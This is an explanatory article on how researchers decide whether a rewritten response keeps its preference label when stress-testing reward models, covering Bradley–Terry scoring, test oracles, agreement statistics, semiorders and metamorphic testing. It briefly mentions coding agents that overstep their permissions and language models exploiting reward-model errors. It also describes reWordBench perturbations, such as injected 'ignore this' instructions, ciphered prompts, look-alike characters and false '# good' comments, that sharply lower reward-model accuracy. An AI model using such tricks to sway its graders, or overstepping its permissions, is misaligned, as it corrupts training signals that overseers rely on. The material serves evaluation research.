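# Label Preservation: Who Decides That a Rewritten Response Keeps Its Preference Label

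## Preference labels, reward models and the need for an oracle

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher for responses that people would like more. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots to give answers that people prefer. Reward models make mistakes, and one way to find these is to take a response that people have already judged, rewrite it in a way that should make it neither better nor worse, and check whether the model still ranks it correctly. The test works only if the rewrite deserves the judgment that people gave the original, a property called label preservation. Whoever or whatever decides whether a rewrite has this property is called the oracle.

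### How a choice becomes a score

Reward models learn from preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled preferred and the other rejected. Take the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean", an example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models. The preferred response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Both name ocean animals, but the prompt asks for two species and the longer response lists three. Someone who likes full sentences might still have chosen the longer one.

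To collect such a pair, developers show both responses to an annotator, who marks a choice on a scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference and a strong one produce the same label. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the labels usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

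A preference label is relative. Lambert points out that the preferred response is often not correct, only better than the alternative, and that sometimes both are wrong. The label is also a judgment that people make under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, contrasts such labels with the ground truth of a mathematical dataset and notes that two reasonable annotators may disagree.

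Most reward models learn from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of someone choosing one item over another depends on the gap between their strengths. For a reward model, the scores play the part of the strengths:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

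Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the preferred (or "chosen") response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The term $r_\theta(x, y)$ is the score that the reward model gives to response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then looks for the parameters that minimise the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the dataset:

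$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives "Dolphin and shark." a score of 2 and the longer response a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the probability of the recorded choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's.

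The derivation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Adding 100 to both would therefore change nothing, and a score of 2 has no meaning by itself. To show that a reward model has made an error, a researcher needs two responses to the same prompt and a reason to believe the model ranked them in the wrong order.

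In RLHF, a language model generates many responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also use the scores to pick the best of N candidate responses without further training, to filter training data, and to compare finished models. These uses involve far more responses than any team of annotators could read.

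### Why a score cannot check itself

That scale is one reason to look for errors. Training sets for reward models are usually small, since human judgment is expensive, and they contain accidental patterns, such as people tending to prefer the longer response. A reward model can learn the pattern instead of the quality people cared about. Wu and colleagues warn that a language model in training will then exploit the error, so that its scores rise while its answers get worse.

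Ordinary benchmarks can miss such errors. When Wu and colleagues began their tests, the best reward models had reached at least 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of preference pairs. In its mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its final answer in one format and the incorrect solution in another. When the researchers swapped the formats without changing the mathematics, ranking accuracy could drop from above 95% to 73%.

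Rewriting can expose the same kind of weakness in everyday text. One paraphrase in reWordBench turns "Dolphin and shark." into "Shark and dolphin." If a reward model ranked that below the response with three animals, the ranking would almost certainly be a mistake. Some researchers also use the mistakes they find to repair the model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) adds misranked rewrites to the training data with the labels they are supposed to have. If one of those labels is wrong, the repair trains the model on an error.

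Pathmanathan and Huang define a failure by two conditions. The rewrite must keep its preference class, meaning that a rewrite of a preferred response is still a preferred response and a rewrite of a rejected one is still non-preferred. And the reward model must reverse the order. For a rewrite $y_c'$ of the preferred response, the second condition is

$$r_\theta(x, y_c') < r_\theta(x, y_r)$$

Anyone with access to the model can quickly check this inequality. The first condition is harder to check because it can't be determined from the model. When a rewrite gets a low score, the model may have undervalued a good response, or it may have correctly marked down a response that the rewriting spoiled. For example, "Dolphins, sharks and other sea creatures" looks like a light edit of the preferred answer, but it no longer names two species. The score can't be used to decide which explanation is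 right, because the model's rankings would then be correct by definition.

In an experiment from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and selected the top-scoring responses under each of three reward models. A separate "gold" model then scored the selections. Of the three models, the standard Bradley–Terry model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model scored those selections lowest. The gold model is itself a reward model used as a proxy for human preference, so the experiment does not establish which responses people would have preferred. It does show that a high score from the model under test is poor evidence of quality when responses were selected for their high scores. A search for failures also selects responses by score, but usually for low scores.

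### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty decades earlier. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour, and they trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The oracle problem is the difficulty of making that distinction. It hardly arises for a program that squares numbers, because a tester can multiply the input by itself and compare the result with the output. Most programs have no such formula, and Barr and colleagues observe that the last resort is then a person with some informal idea of what the program should do.

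The imbalance is worse for language. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) note in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* that new text to test a model on is abundant, while the human labels that usually serve as the oracle are scarce and expensive. A program can produce a thousand rewrites in minutes, but someone then has to decide which ones keep their labels.

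Barr and colleagues also distinguish two ways an oracle can go wrong, by comparing it with the ground truth, a perfect oracle that always gives the right answer. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The same terms apply to rewrites. An unsound oracle can accept a spoiled rewrite, so that the reward model's justified low score is counted as a failure and inflates the failure count. An incomplete oracle rejects some good rewrites, which lowers the count by removing any real failures on them. A failure count is therefore hard to interpret without some knowledge of the oracle used.

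Barr and colleagues allow, as a philosophical point, that human oracles could be correct by definition if correctness is simply a human assessment. That sounds strained for software, but it is close to literally true of preference labels, because a label records what somebody chose. In reward learning theory, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses "oracle" for the human labeller or scoring model that compares two answers and reveals a preference. But that oracle compared only the original responses, so a second oracle has to judge whether the label still holds for the rewrite.

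Researchers have used four kinds:

- A rule can guarantee the label, as when Wu and colleagues put identical quotation marks around both responses in a pair, so that any loss of style falls on both alike.
- A similarity measure accepts a rewrite whose text is close enough to the original; for some of their machine-made rewrites, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is the maximum.
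- People can read the rewrite and decide which label it deserves.
- A model judge, meaning a language model in place of a person, can make the same decision, and Pathmanathan and Huang used two of them, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.

All four kinds of oracle can be wrong, including rules that seem safe. Cho and colleagues ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using rules for how a model's outputs for related inputs should compare. They checked 937 of the reported violations by hand, and only about 60% were real faults. People are the usual standard for checking the other three, but they cost the most, so researchers tend to have them label a sample and measure how well the cheaper oracle matches their labels.

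### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same label. Its weakness is that two judges will often agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written $\kappa$, tries to subtract the luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement. $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each judge assigned labels at random in their own overall proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

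Imagine that a person and a model judge each look at 100 rewrites and decide whether the original label still holds.

| | Person: label kept | Person: label changed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge: label kept | 75 | 10 | 85 |
| Model judge: label changed | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The person and the model judge in the table agree on 75 + 5 = 80 rewrites, so $P_o$ is 0.80. Each answers "kept" 85% of the time, so chance would produce an agreement of 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa is therefore 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22. If the two labels had been equally common, with 40 agreements on each, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60. A judge that approved every rewrite would agree with this person 85% of the time, more often than the model judge does, but its kappa would be 0.

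Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges and shuffled the order of the responses in RewardBench so that the preferred one was equally likely to come first or second. With the labels balanced in this way, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the benchmark on 83% of pairs and had a kappa of 0.62. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared model judges with human annotators on several types of violation. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for improper file reading and −0.02 for exhausting a computer's resources. Resource violations were so rare that a few disagreements brought kappa close to zero despite high raw agreement.

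Not all statisticians trust kappa's correction for chance agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show that 85% agreement can give a kappa of 0.70 or 0.32 depending on how the labels are distributed, and they recommend a different statistic. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes a more basic objection, that when most cases truly belong to one class, two skilled judges will agree on that class because they are right, but kappa discounts their agreement as chance. Norman and colleagues still want kappa to be the main figure reported for model judges, with raw agreement beside it.

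The objection has some merit for rewrites, since a careful rewriting method should produce mostly valid ones. But the few spoiled rewrites are the harmful ones, because each one that is accepted can cause a false failure. One remedy, which Shankar and Bangdiwala credit to Cicchetti and Feinstein, is to report agreement separately for each label. In the table above, the model judge accepted 75 of the 85 rewrites that the person considered valid and 10 of the 15 considered spoiled.

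## What it means for a rewrite to keep its label

A judge who accepts or rejects a rewrite has to know what the rewrite was supposed to keep. The rewrite might have to mean the same as the original, be as good, still beat the other response in the pair, or still be harmless. A rewrite can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

### Four relations

Take a prompt, a response $y$, its rewrite $y'$ and a rival $z$, which is the other response in the preference pair. Let $q(y)$ stand for the quality of a response by whatever criterion the annotators use. Four relations are then possible:

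- Same meaning: a reader would learn the same things from $y'$ as from $y$.
- Same quality: the two are equally good, so $q(y') = q(y)$.
- Same order: $y'$ compares with $z$ as $y$ did, whether that was better, worse or tied.
- Same class: $y$ and $y'$ fall on the same side of a fixed standard, such as harmlessness, whatever the rival is like.

A preference label records which of two responses is better, so a rewrite keeps its label if the same response is still better afterward. A rewrite that is as good as the original always keeps the label, because it compares with any other response as the original did. A rewrite that is worse than the original can also keep the label if the other response is weak enough. Preserving the meaning guarantees the label only if annotators judge content alone. For example, if one solution to a mathematics problem is correct, the other is not, and only correctness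 counts, then any rewrite that leaves the mathematics unchanged keeps the label.

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 10, and that the original is a 7 and its rewrite is a 5. If the other response in the pair is a 4, the original wins by 3 points and the rewrite wins by 1, so the label is still correct. If the other response is a 6, the original wins by 1 point but the rewrite loses by 1, so the label should be reversed. A judge who sees only the original and the rewrite therefore can't always tell whether the label is still correct.

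A preference label compares one response with another, while a class such as "harmless" applies to a response on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* draws the same distinction between preference, which compares items, and concepts such as "good", which evaluate a single item.

*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, distinguishes annotators' relative feedback, such as a choice between two responses, from their absolute feedback, such as a rating on a scale. If an annotator rates two responses 7 and 4, a judge knows that the better one leads by 3 points. A choice alone doesn't show this margin, so the judge doesn't know how much worse the better response can get before the label no longer holds.

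Class and order often go together. Annotators who put safety first will prefer a harmless response to a harmful one. Pathmanathan and Huang have such cases in mind when they give harmlessness as an example of what makes a response preferred. But a pair can also consist of two harmless responses or two harmful ones. In such a pair, a rewrite of the preferred response can stay in its class and still rank below the other response.

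### Rewriting one response or both

Quotation marks leave an answer's meaning alone but make its style worse, so Wu and colleagues add them to both responses and compare rankings rather than scores. Using $x'$ and $z'$ for the altered prompt and rival, their requirement is

$$r_\theta(x, y) > r_\theta(x, z) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad r_\theta(x', y') > r_\theta(x', z')$$

Whether two responses stay in the correct order after a rewrite depends on how much quality each one loses. Let $g = q(y) - q(z)$ be the original gap in favour of $y$, and let $\ell_y$ and $\ell_z$ be the losses. Then $y$ stays ahead as long as $\ell_y - \ell_z < g$, or $\ell_y < g$ if only $y$ changes. Suppose $y$ scores 7, $z$ scores 6, and quotation marks around a response lower its score by 2. If both responses get quotation marks, the scores become 5 and 4 and the order holds. If only $y$ gets them, it drops to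 5 and falls below $z$.

Making the same change to both responses helps preserve the label only if both lose a similar amount of quality. Wu and colleagues put ten quotation marks on each side of a response, which clutters a short answer like "Dolphin and shark." much more than a page of prose. If the short answer's score fell from 7 to 5 and the long one's only from 6 to 5.5, the long answer would become the better one.

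Pathmanathan and Huang rewrite only one response in a pair and compare it with the original version of the other, so anything lost in the rewriting is not offset by a similar loss in the other response. The advantage is that when the model's ranking flips, the cause must lie in the one text that changed. If both responses were rewritten, it could lie in either.

A rewrite of the rejected response can invalidate the label by making the response better. In the ocean-species example, the prompt asks for two animals, and the rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins. One reWordBench transformation deletes a random word. If it deleted "whales", the answer would name two animals, and the reason for rejecting it would be gone.

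### When the relations come apart

For example, a prompt might ask for instructions to build a weapon. The preferred response politely refuses, and a rewrite scrambles the refusal into "Sorry help cannot I with that." The rewrite is much worse, and a reader may have to guess at its meaning, but it is still harmless. A judge deciding only on harmlessness should approve it.

Whether the rewrite keeps its preference label depends on the other response. If the other response gives working instructions for the weapon, annotators who put safety first would still choose the garbled refusal. If it is a clear but slightly curt refusal, they would probably now choose it instead. The harmlessness judgment is correct in both cases, but it determines which response they prefer only in the first.

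Added detail can make a response better by one criterion and worse by another. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), who present *SANE*, a system that writes tests for model judges, observe that relevant detail should lower a score for concision but raise a score for coverage if it supplies something important that was missing. We therefore can't say whether the rewrite is as good as the original until someone chooses the criterion.

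Preference labels seldom come with a reason. Two annotators might both have chosen "Dolphin and shark.", one because it was short and the other because it named exactly two animals. If a rewrite turns it into "The dolphin, which is a mammal, and the shark, which is a fish", the second annotator's reason still holds, but the first's doesn't, because the rewrite is now longer than the response it was compared with. The two annotators might therefore disagree about the rewrite even though they agreed about the original.

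### Chains of rewrites

A search can also rewrite its own rewrites repeatedly. If the judge compares each version only with the one before, small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose readers can't detect a difference of 1 point or less, and each of ten rewrites lowers the quality by half a point. Every version then seems as good as the one before, yet the quality falls from 7 to 2. The table compares versions in this chain with a rival response of quality 4.

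| Version | Quality | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original | Compared with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | | | Better |
| Rewrites 1 and 2 | 6.5 and 6 | Tied | Tied | Better |
| Rewrite 3 | 5.5 | Tied | Worse | Better |
| Rewrites 4 to 8 | 5 down to 3 | Tied | Worse | Tied |
| Rewrites 9 and 10 | 2.5 and 2 | Tied | Worse | Worse |

The chain works because indifference is not transitive. A can be tied with B, and B with C, while A is noticeably better than C. Luce (1956) gave the classic formal account in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*. Economists had generally assumed that indifference was transitive, which sorts all options into groups of equals. If that were true of responses, a search could move within a group indefinitely without losing quality.

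Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes Luce's counterexample, in which someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The first of 401 cups has one cube's worth of sugar, and each later cup has a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last has five. The drinker can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups and is indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

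Luce's solution was a kind of ordering known as a semiorder. Every item has a utility, meaning a number for how good it is to the person choosing, but the person notices a difference only if it is large enough. Suzuki gives the exact statement, which Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved for any finite set of items. A preference relation is a semiorder exactly when there are utilities $u$ such that, for a fixed positive threshold $\delta$,

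$$a \succ b \quad \text{exactly when} \quad u(a) > u(b) + \delta$$

Two items are tied if neither is preferred to the other, which happens when their utilities differ by $\delta$ or less. In the chain of rewrites, $\delta$ is 1.

Semiorders also have a definition that does not mention utilities. It has three conditions:

- Nothing is preferred to itself.
- If $a \succ b$ and $c \succ d$, then $a \succ d$ or $c \succ b$.
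- If $a \succ b$ and $b \succ c$, then for any other item $d$, either $a \succ d$ or $d \succ c$.

The second condition holds because the threshold is the same everywhere, so whichever of $b$ and $d$ has the lower utility (or either, if they are equal) must lose to both $a$ and $c$. Under the third condition, no item can be tied with both ends of a chain of two noticeable differences, because the ends are more than two thresholds apart. Strict preference is therefore still transitive in a semiorder, though ties need not be.

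The formula also implies that reversing a clear preference takes at least three rewrites, each tied with the one before. Suppose the original is noticeably better than its rival, so $u(y) > u(z) + \delta$. A rewrite tied with the original has lost at most $\delta$, so it is still better than the rival, though perhaps not noticeably. A second unnoticed loss can make it slightly worse than the rival, but readers would call the two tied. The rival can be noticeably better only after a third. A judge who compares every version with the original and accepts only ties can therefore prevent a reversal, but can't keep a clear preference from becoming a tie.

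The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by Warren Quinn in which a person has a device in their body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up adds too little pain to notice. Once a week the person may move up one setting for $10,000, but they may never go back. Each step looks worth taking, but eventually the person would give up all the money to return to 0. A similar problem arises in a failure search if each step lowers the reward model's score but also reduces quality by an amount nobody notices.

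Some philosophers and economists think rational preferences must be transitive, and would attribute the coffee drinker's ties to a limited sense of taste. Luce's account is compatible with this view, since it treats the utilities as fully ordered and the threshold as a limit on the differences a person can notice. "Same quality" can therefore mean either that two responses are equally good or that nobody can tell them apart. If each rewrite were exactly as good as the one before, the last would be as good as the first, but annotators can only report that they see no difference. It is therefore safer to compare the last version directly with the rival response.

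### The argument for a failure

Anyone who reports that a rewrite has exposed a failure is relying on an argument with three premises:

1. The original label is right, so $y$ deserves to rank above $z$.
2. The rewrite keeps the label, so whatever $y$ deserved against $z$, $y'$ deserves too.
3. The reward model ranks $y'$ below $z$.

The conclusion that the model is wrong about $y'$ and $z$ follows if the premises are true, but each premise is open to challenge.

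The original label may hide a tie. Many datasets give annotators no way to record one, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that they then pick either response with equal probability. If so, the label on a tied pair is random, and a model that ranks the rewrite below the rival has not made a clear mistake. A label can also hide disagreement, which Xu and colleagues distinguish from a tie because people prefer different responses instead of being indifferent between them. Some responses may also be hard to compare, such as one that is accurate but cold and another that is warm but vague.

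The best reply is to use only pairs on which several annotators agreed. Five people choosing at random would all agree only about 6% of the time, so this would remove most of the pairs labeled at random. It would also remove many difficult pairs, so the results would apply mainly to easy ones. Even a unanimous label is correct only relative to the people whose preferences count.

The second premise may fail because the judge checked the wrong relation. Confirming that a rewrite means the same as the original, or that it is still harmless, does not show that it is still preferred to the rival response. A general rule about an edit may also fail in a particular case, so Ludwick and Hsiao check separately whether the rule suits the criterion, whether the new text contains the intended edit, and whether the expected effect holds for that text.

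A researcher can answer this objection by showing people $y'$ and $z$ side by side and asking which is better. Their answer gives the correct label directly, so it replaces the first premise as well as the second. But this requires a new human comparison for every rewrite, which the assumption of label preservation was meant to avoid. A reply that takes less work is to choose pairs with a wide gap in quality, where a moderate loss could not change the order.

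The third premise depends on a judgment about how large a score gap must be to matter, because a reward model has no threshold like the coffee drinker's. It ranks one response higher unless the scores are exactly equal, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.01 gives the higher-scoring response a 0.5025 probability of being preferred, which is close to chance. Researchers can set a margin in advance and count a reversal only when the gap exceeds it.

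One can also object to blaming the model even when all three premises hold. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that scores force all responses into a single order, while human preferences may be intransitive or partly random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. Someone prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. Any model that gives each box a score must get at least one of these comparisons wrong.

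A model can always avoid an error on a single rewrite by scoring both $y$ and $y'$ above $z$, because those two comparisons don't form a cycle. But if other comparisons complete a cycle, correcting the ranking of $y'$ may only move the error to another pair.

### Inconsistent or wrong

A researcher who doubts the original label can still make a weaker claim, that the model is inconsistent. Suppose the model ranks $y$ above $z$ but $y'$ below $z$. If the second premise holds, both pairs have the same correct label, so one of the rankings must be wrong unless that label is a tie. If it is a tie, neither ranking is clearly wrong, but the model has still changed its ranking without a good reason.

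To claim that the model is inconsistent in this way, the researcher needs only the second and third premises and a check of how the model ranked the original pair. The first premise is also needed to claim that the model misranked the rewrite in particular.

Suppose an annotator chose $y$ by mistake and $z$ is really the better response. The model wrongly ranks $y$ above $z$, matching the label, but correctly ranks $y'$ below $z$. A test that assumes the label is right would count the correct ranking as the failure.

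Consistency does not show that a model is right, either. A model that ranks both $y$ and $y'$ below $z$ is consistent, but if all three premises hold, it is wrong both times.

Wu and colleagues use both kinds of measure. Their requirement that the ranking stay the same can be checked without knowing which response is better. Their main reported figure, the drop in ranking accuracy, depends on the labels because accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the response labelled as the winner. For example, rewriting might reverse the model's ranking in 20 of 100 pairs. If the model goes from agreeing with the label to disagreeing in 15 of those pairs, and from disagreeing to agreeing in the other 5, accuracy drops by 10 percentage points. If the original labels on 2 of the 15 are wrong, correcting them reduces the drop to 6 points but leaves the number of reversals at 20.

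## Labels kept by construction: invariance tests and metamorphic relations

A researcher can avoid judging rewrites one at a time by choosing a change that can't affect the label and applying it by rule. For example, adding a space before every full stop should not turn a good answer into a bad one. The researcher decides this once, before any rewrites exist, and the decision covers every rewrite the rule produces. This saves work, but a mistake about the rule can invalidate every test that uses it.

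### Metamorphic relations

Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new test cases from ones that a program had apparently passed. Their method does not assume a test oracle, but it generally requires knowledge of the problem domain.

Suppose a program that squares numbers returns 1,369 for 37. A tester who can't confirm that figure can still test the program by running it on −37, because a number and its negative have the same square. If the two outputs differ, at least one is wrong.

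A metamorphic relation states this kind of expectation. It links a relation between inputs, $R_i$, to a relation between outputs, $R_o$. For a program $f$ and two or more inputs, Cho and colleagues write it as

$$R_i(x_1, \ldots, x_n) \Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1), \ldots, f(x_n))$$

In the example, $R_i$ is "$x_2 = -x_1$" and $R_o$ is "the outputs are equal". The test reports a fault when $R_i$ holds and $R_o$ does not.

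One metamorphic relation in *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) is that adding random spaces to a text should not change a language model's answer to a question about it.

1. The tester gives GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asks what geological features glaciers form. The model must use only this sentence and write "unknown" if it can't answer. It writes "unknown".
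2. A program adds spaces at random, and the tester asks again. The model now answers "cirque".
3. The two answers should be the same but differ, so the test reports a fault.

The tester does not need to know that "unknown" was the right answer. For a reward model, the inputs are an original preference pair and its rewritten version, and the output relation is that the model ranks both pairs the same way.

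Much of the vocabulary for such tests of language software comes from CheckList, a framework that *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced for the language models of the time. It has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one behaviour. An invariance test changes the input and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test changes the input and checks that the output moves in a certain direction. For example, a sentiment model should not rate a film review as more positive after a complaint is added.

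In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those who didn't and found almost three times as many bugs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) notes that CheckList exposed weaknesses in how commercial models handled negation.

According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an invariance test applies "label-preserving perturbations". This definition assumes that the label is preserved, so the designer still needs a reason to believe it is. The reason might be that readers ignore the change, that a program still runs the same way, or that the change makes both responses equally worse.

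### The transformations in reWordBench

Wu and colleagues used all three reasons in reWordBench, which applies 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench. Nine use fixed templates, ten imitate the noise of ordinary use, and nine target particular domains: four alter Python code, one alters mathematics answers and four concern safety. The researchers tested ten leading reward models. The table shows the ranking accuracy of one of them, an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, for twelve of the transformations. Its accuracy before transformation varies because not every transformation applies to every pair.

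| Change | Reason to expect the same label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and both responses | Both responses lose style | 91% | 92% |
| Spaces around punctuation | The words are the same | 92% | 91% |
| Preferred response copied above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | The responses are the same | 91% | 82% |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | The responses are the same | 91% | 66% |
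| Paraphrase by a language model | The model's instructions were to keep the meaning | 91% | 75% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | Readers see no difference | 90% | 59% |
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | The text stays similar | 91% | 89% |
| Code shortened by renaming variables and removing spaces | The program does the same thing | 93% | 91% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | Comments do not run | 93% | 93% |
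| "# bad" after the preferred program's lines, "# good" after the other's | Comments do not run | 93% | 22% |
| Each program followed by the other | The added code never runs | 93% | 15% |
| Answer formats swapped in mathematics | The mathematics is the same | 95% | 73% |

The templates give a strong guarantee that the label is kept, because a program inserts text that the designer can inspect in advance. But the designer can still miss problems. If a template puts a copy of the preferred response above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, a strict reader might mark the response down for repeating text that was supposed to be ignored.

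A template can also contain an error. The Rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and a variant called Rot-2 moves it two. The paper's printed Rot-2 prompt wrongly describes the shift as 13 places. If the tested prompts had the same wording, the reward models received contradictory instructions. One model's accuracy fell from 92% to 19% on Rot-2, but it also fell to 28% on Rot-13, where the description is correct, so the error can't explain most of the drop.

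For code, the guarantee comes from the rules of the programming language. Python ignores comments, and the Python examples in RewardBench all end in a return statement, so code added after it never runs. Neither kind of addition changes what the program does, so the label still holds if people preferred one program because it worked and the other did not.

The effect of the comments also depended on whether both programs got the same one. With "# bad" on both programs, the ten models ranged from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 22. With "# bad" on the preferred program and "# good" on the other, every model lost between 35 and 86 points. A reader who checked the code would see that the comments were false and still choose the working program.

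In the mathematics test, the Skywork model's score fell the most of the ten models. InternLM2-20B rose from 94% to 95%, so the swap itself does not make the correct solution hard to recognise.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformations that imitate ordinary noise have no such guarantee. These include paraphrases, typing errors, translation into Spanish and back, and back-transcription, which converts text to speech and then back to text. In the paper's example, back-transcription turns the preferred response, "Dolphin and shark.", into "Dolphin in Shark.", and changes "sharks" to "sharps" in the rejected response. A reader could reasonably doubt whether the preferred response still names two animals.

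The similarity filter covered only three of these ten transformations: back-translation, back-transcription and word deletion. Wu and colleagues used the Universal Sentence Encoder to turn the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. If the similarity was below 0.7, they generated another text, and after ten failures they left the case out. For paraphrases, they relied on instructing a language model to keep the meaning "completely" the same, and on small manual checks whose results they describe only as reasonable.

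Replacing a Latin "e" with the look-alike Cyrillic letter changes the character's code but nothing that a reader sees. If the label records what readers prefer, the swap should not change it, so this guarantee is stronger than the one for paraphrase. One model's accuracy still fell from 90% to 51%, about the level of guessing.

How much of the drop on paraphrases could come from spoiled rewrites? Suppose the Skywork model is really as accurate after paraphrasing as before, at 91%, but that paraphrasing reverses the correct order in a share $s$ of the pairs. On those pairs the test counts the model as right only when it is wrong, so the measured accuracy is

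$$0.91(1 - s) + 0.09s = 0.91 - 0.82s$$

If $s$ were 5%, measured accuracy would fall by about 4 points without any fault in the model. To explain the whole drop to 75%, $s$ would have to be nearly 20%. Someone checking even a small sample by hand would probably notice one reversal in every five pairs, so most of the drop is likely real. Determining exactly how much would require a count of the spoiled paraphrases.

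Wu and colleagues mainly tested rankings, because few changes leave a response exactly as good as before, but they also examined the scores. Some transformations that hardly affected accuracy changed the scores a great deal, which could make reinforcement learning unstable. Swapping the mathematics formats lowered the scores of correct solutions and raised those of incorrect ones. Wu and colleagues therefore regard the accuracy drops as a lower bound on the effect of the models' brittleness.

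The drops also changed which model ranked first. Among the seven of the ten models that score each response separately, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

The repair that Wu and colleagues propose does aim for equal scores. They trained a reward model with an extra penalty whenever it scored a response and its paraphrase differently:

$$\big(r(x, y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)^2$$

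Here $s$ is the score that people gave the response, $y'$ is the paraphrase and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. On a set of difficult conversations, the average accuracy drop shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and the improvement extended to kinds of change not used in training. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. The penalty relies on a stronger assumption than the tests do, because it treats every paraphrase as equal in quality to its original, whereas a ranking test only requires that the responses stay in the same order.

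### How often the guarantee fails

Cho and colleagues counted spoiled tests, though for language models rather than reward models. They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and rating sentiment. On average, 18% of the tests reported a violation.

The researchers inspected a sample of the violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms. The paper's introduction rounds the first figure to 60% and calls it a "true positive (FP) rate", but the results section confirms that it refers to real faults. The introduction gives the sample size as 937 violations, while the results section gives 967. The larger number fits the sampling plan better, since three violations from each of the 324 combinations of model, task and relation would make 972.

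The 62% figure weights every combination equally, so it is an average over kinds of test, not the share of real faults among all violations. In the LLMORPH paper, Cho and colleagues report false-positive rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

False alarms most often came from the change to the input. Under one relation, a misspelled word should not affect the answer, but the program changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Replacing a word with a synonym can also suit one task and not another. Changing "tallest" to "highest" leaves a question about a building intact, but changing "great" to "superb" may make a film review more positive.

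Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. A similarity measure sometimes failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown", or treated "son" and "successor" as contradictory descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I. Reward models mostly avoid this problem because they return numbers, which a program can compare exactly, but faulty changes to the input can still cause false alarms.

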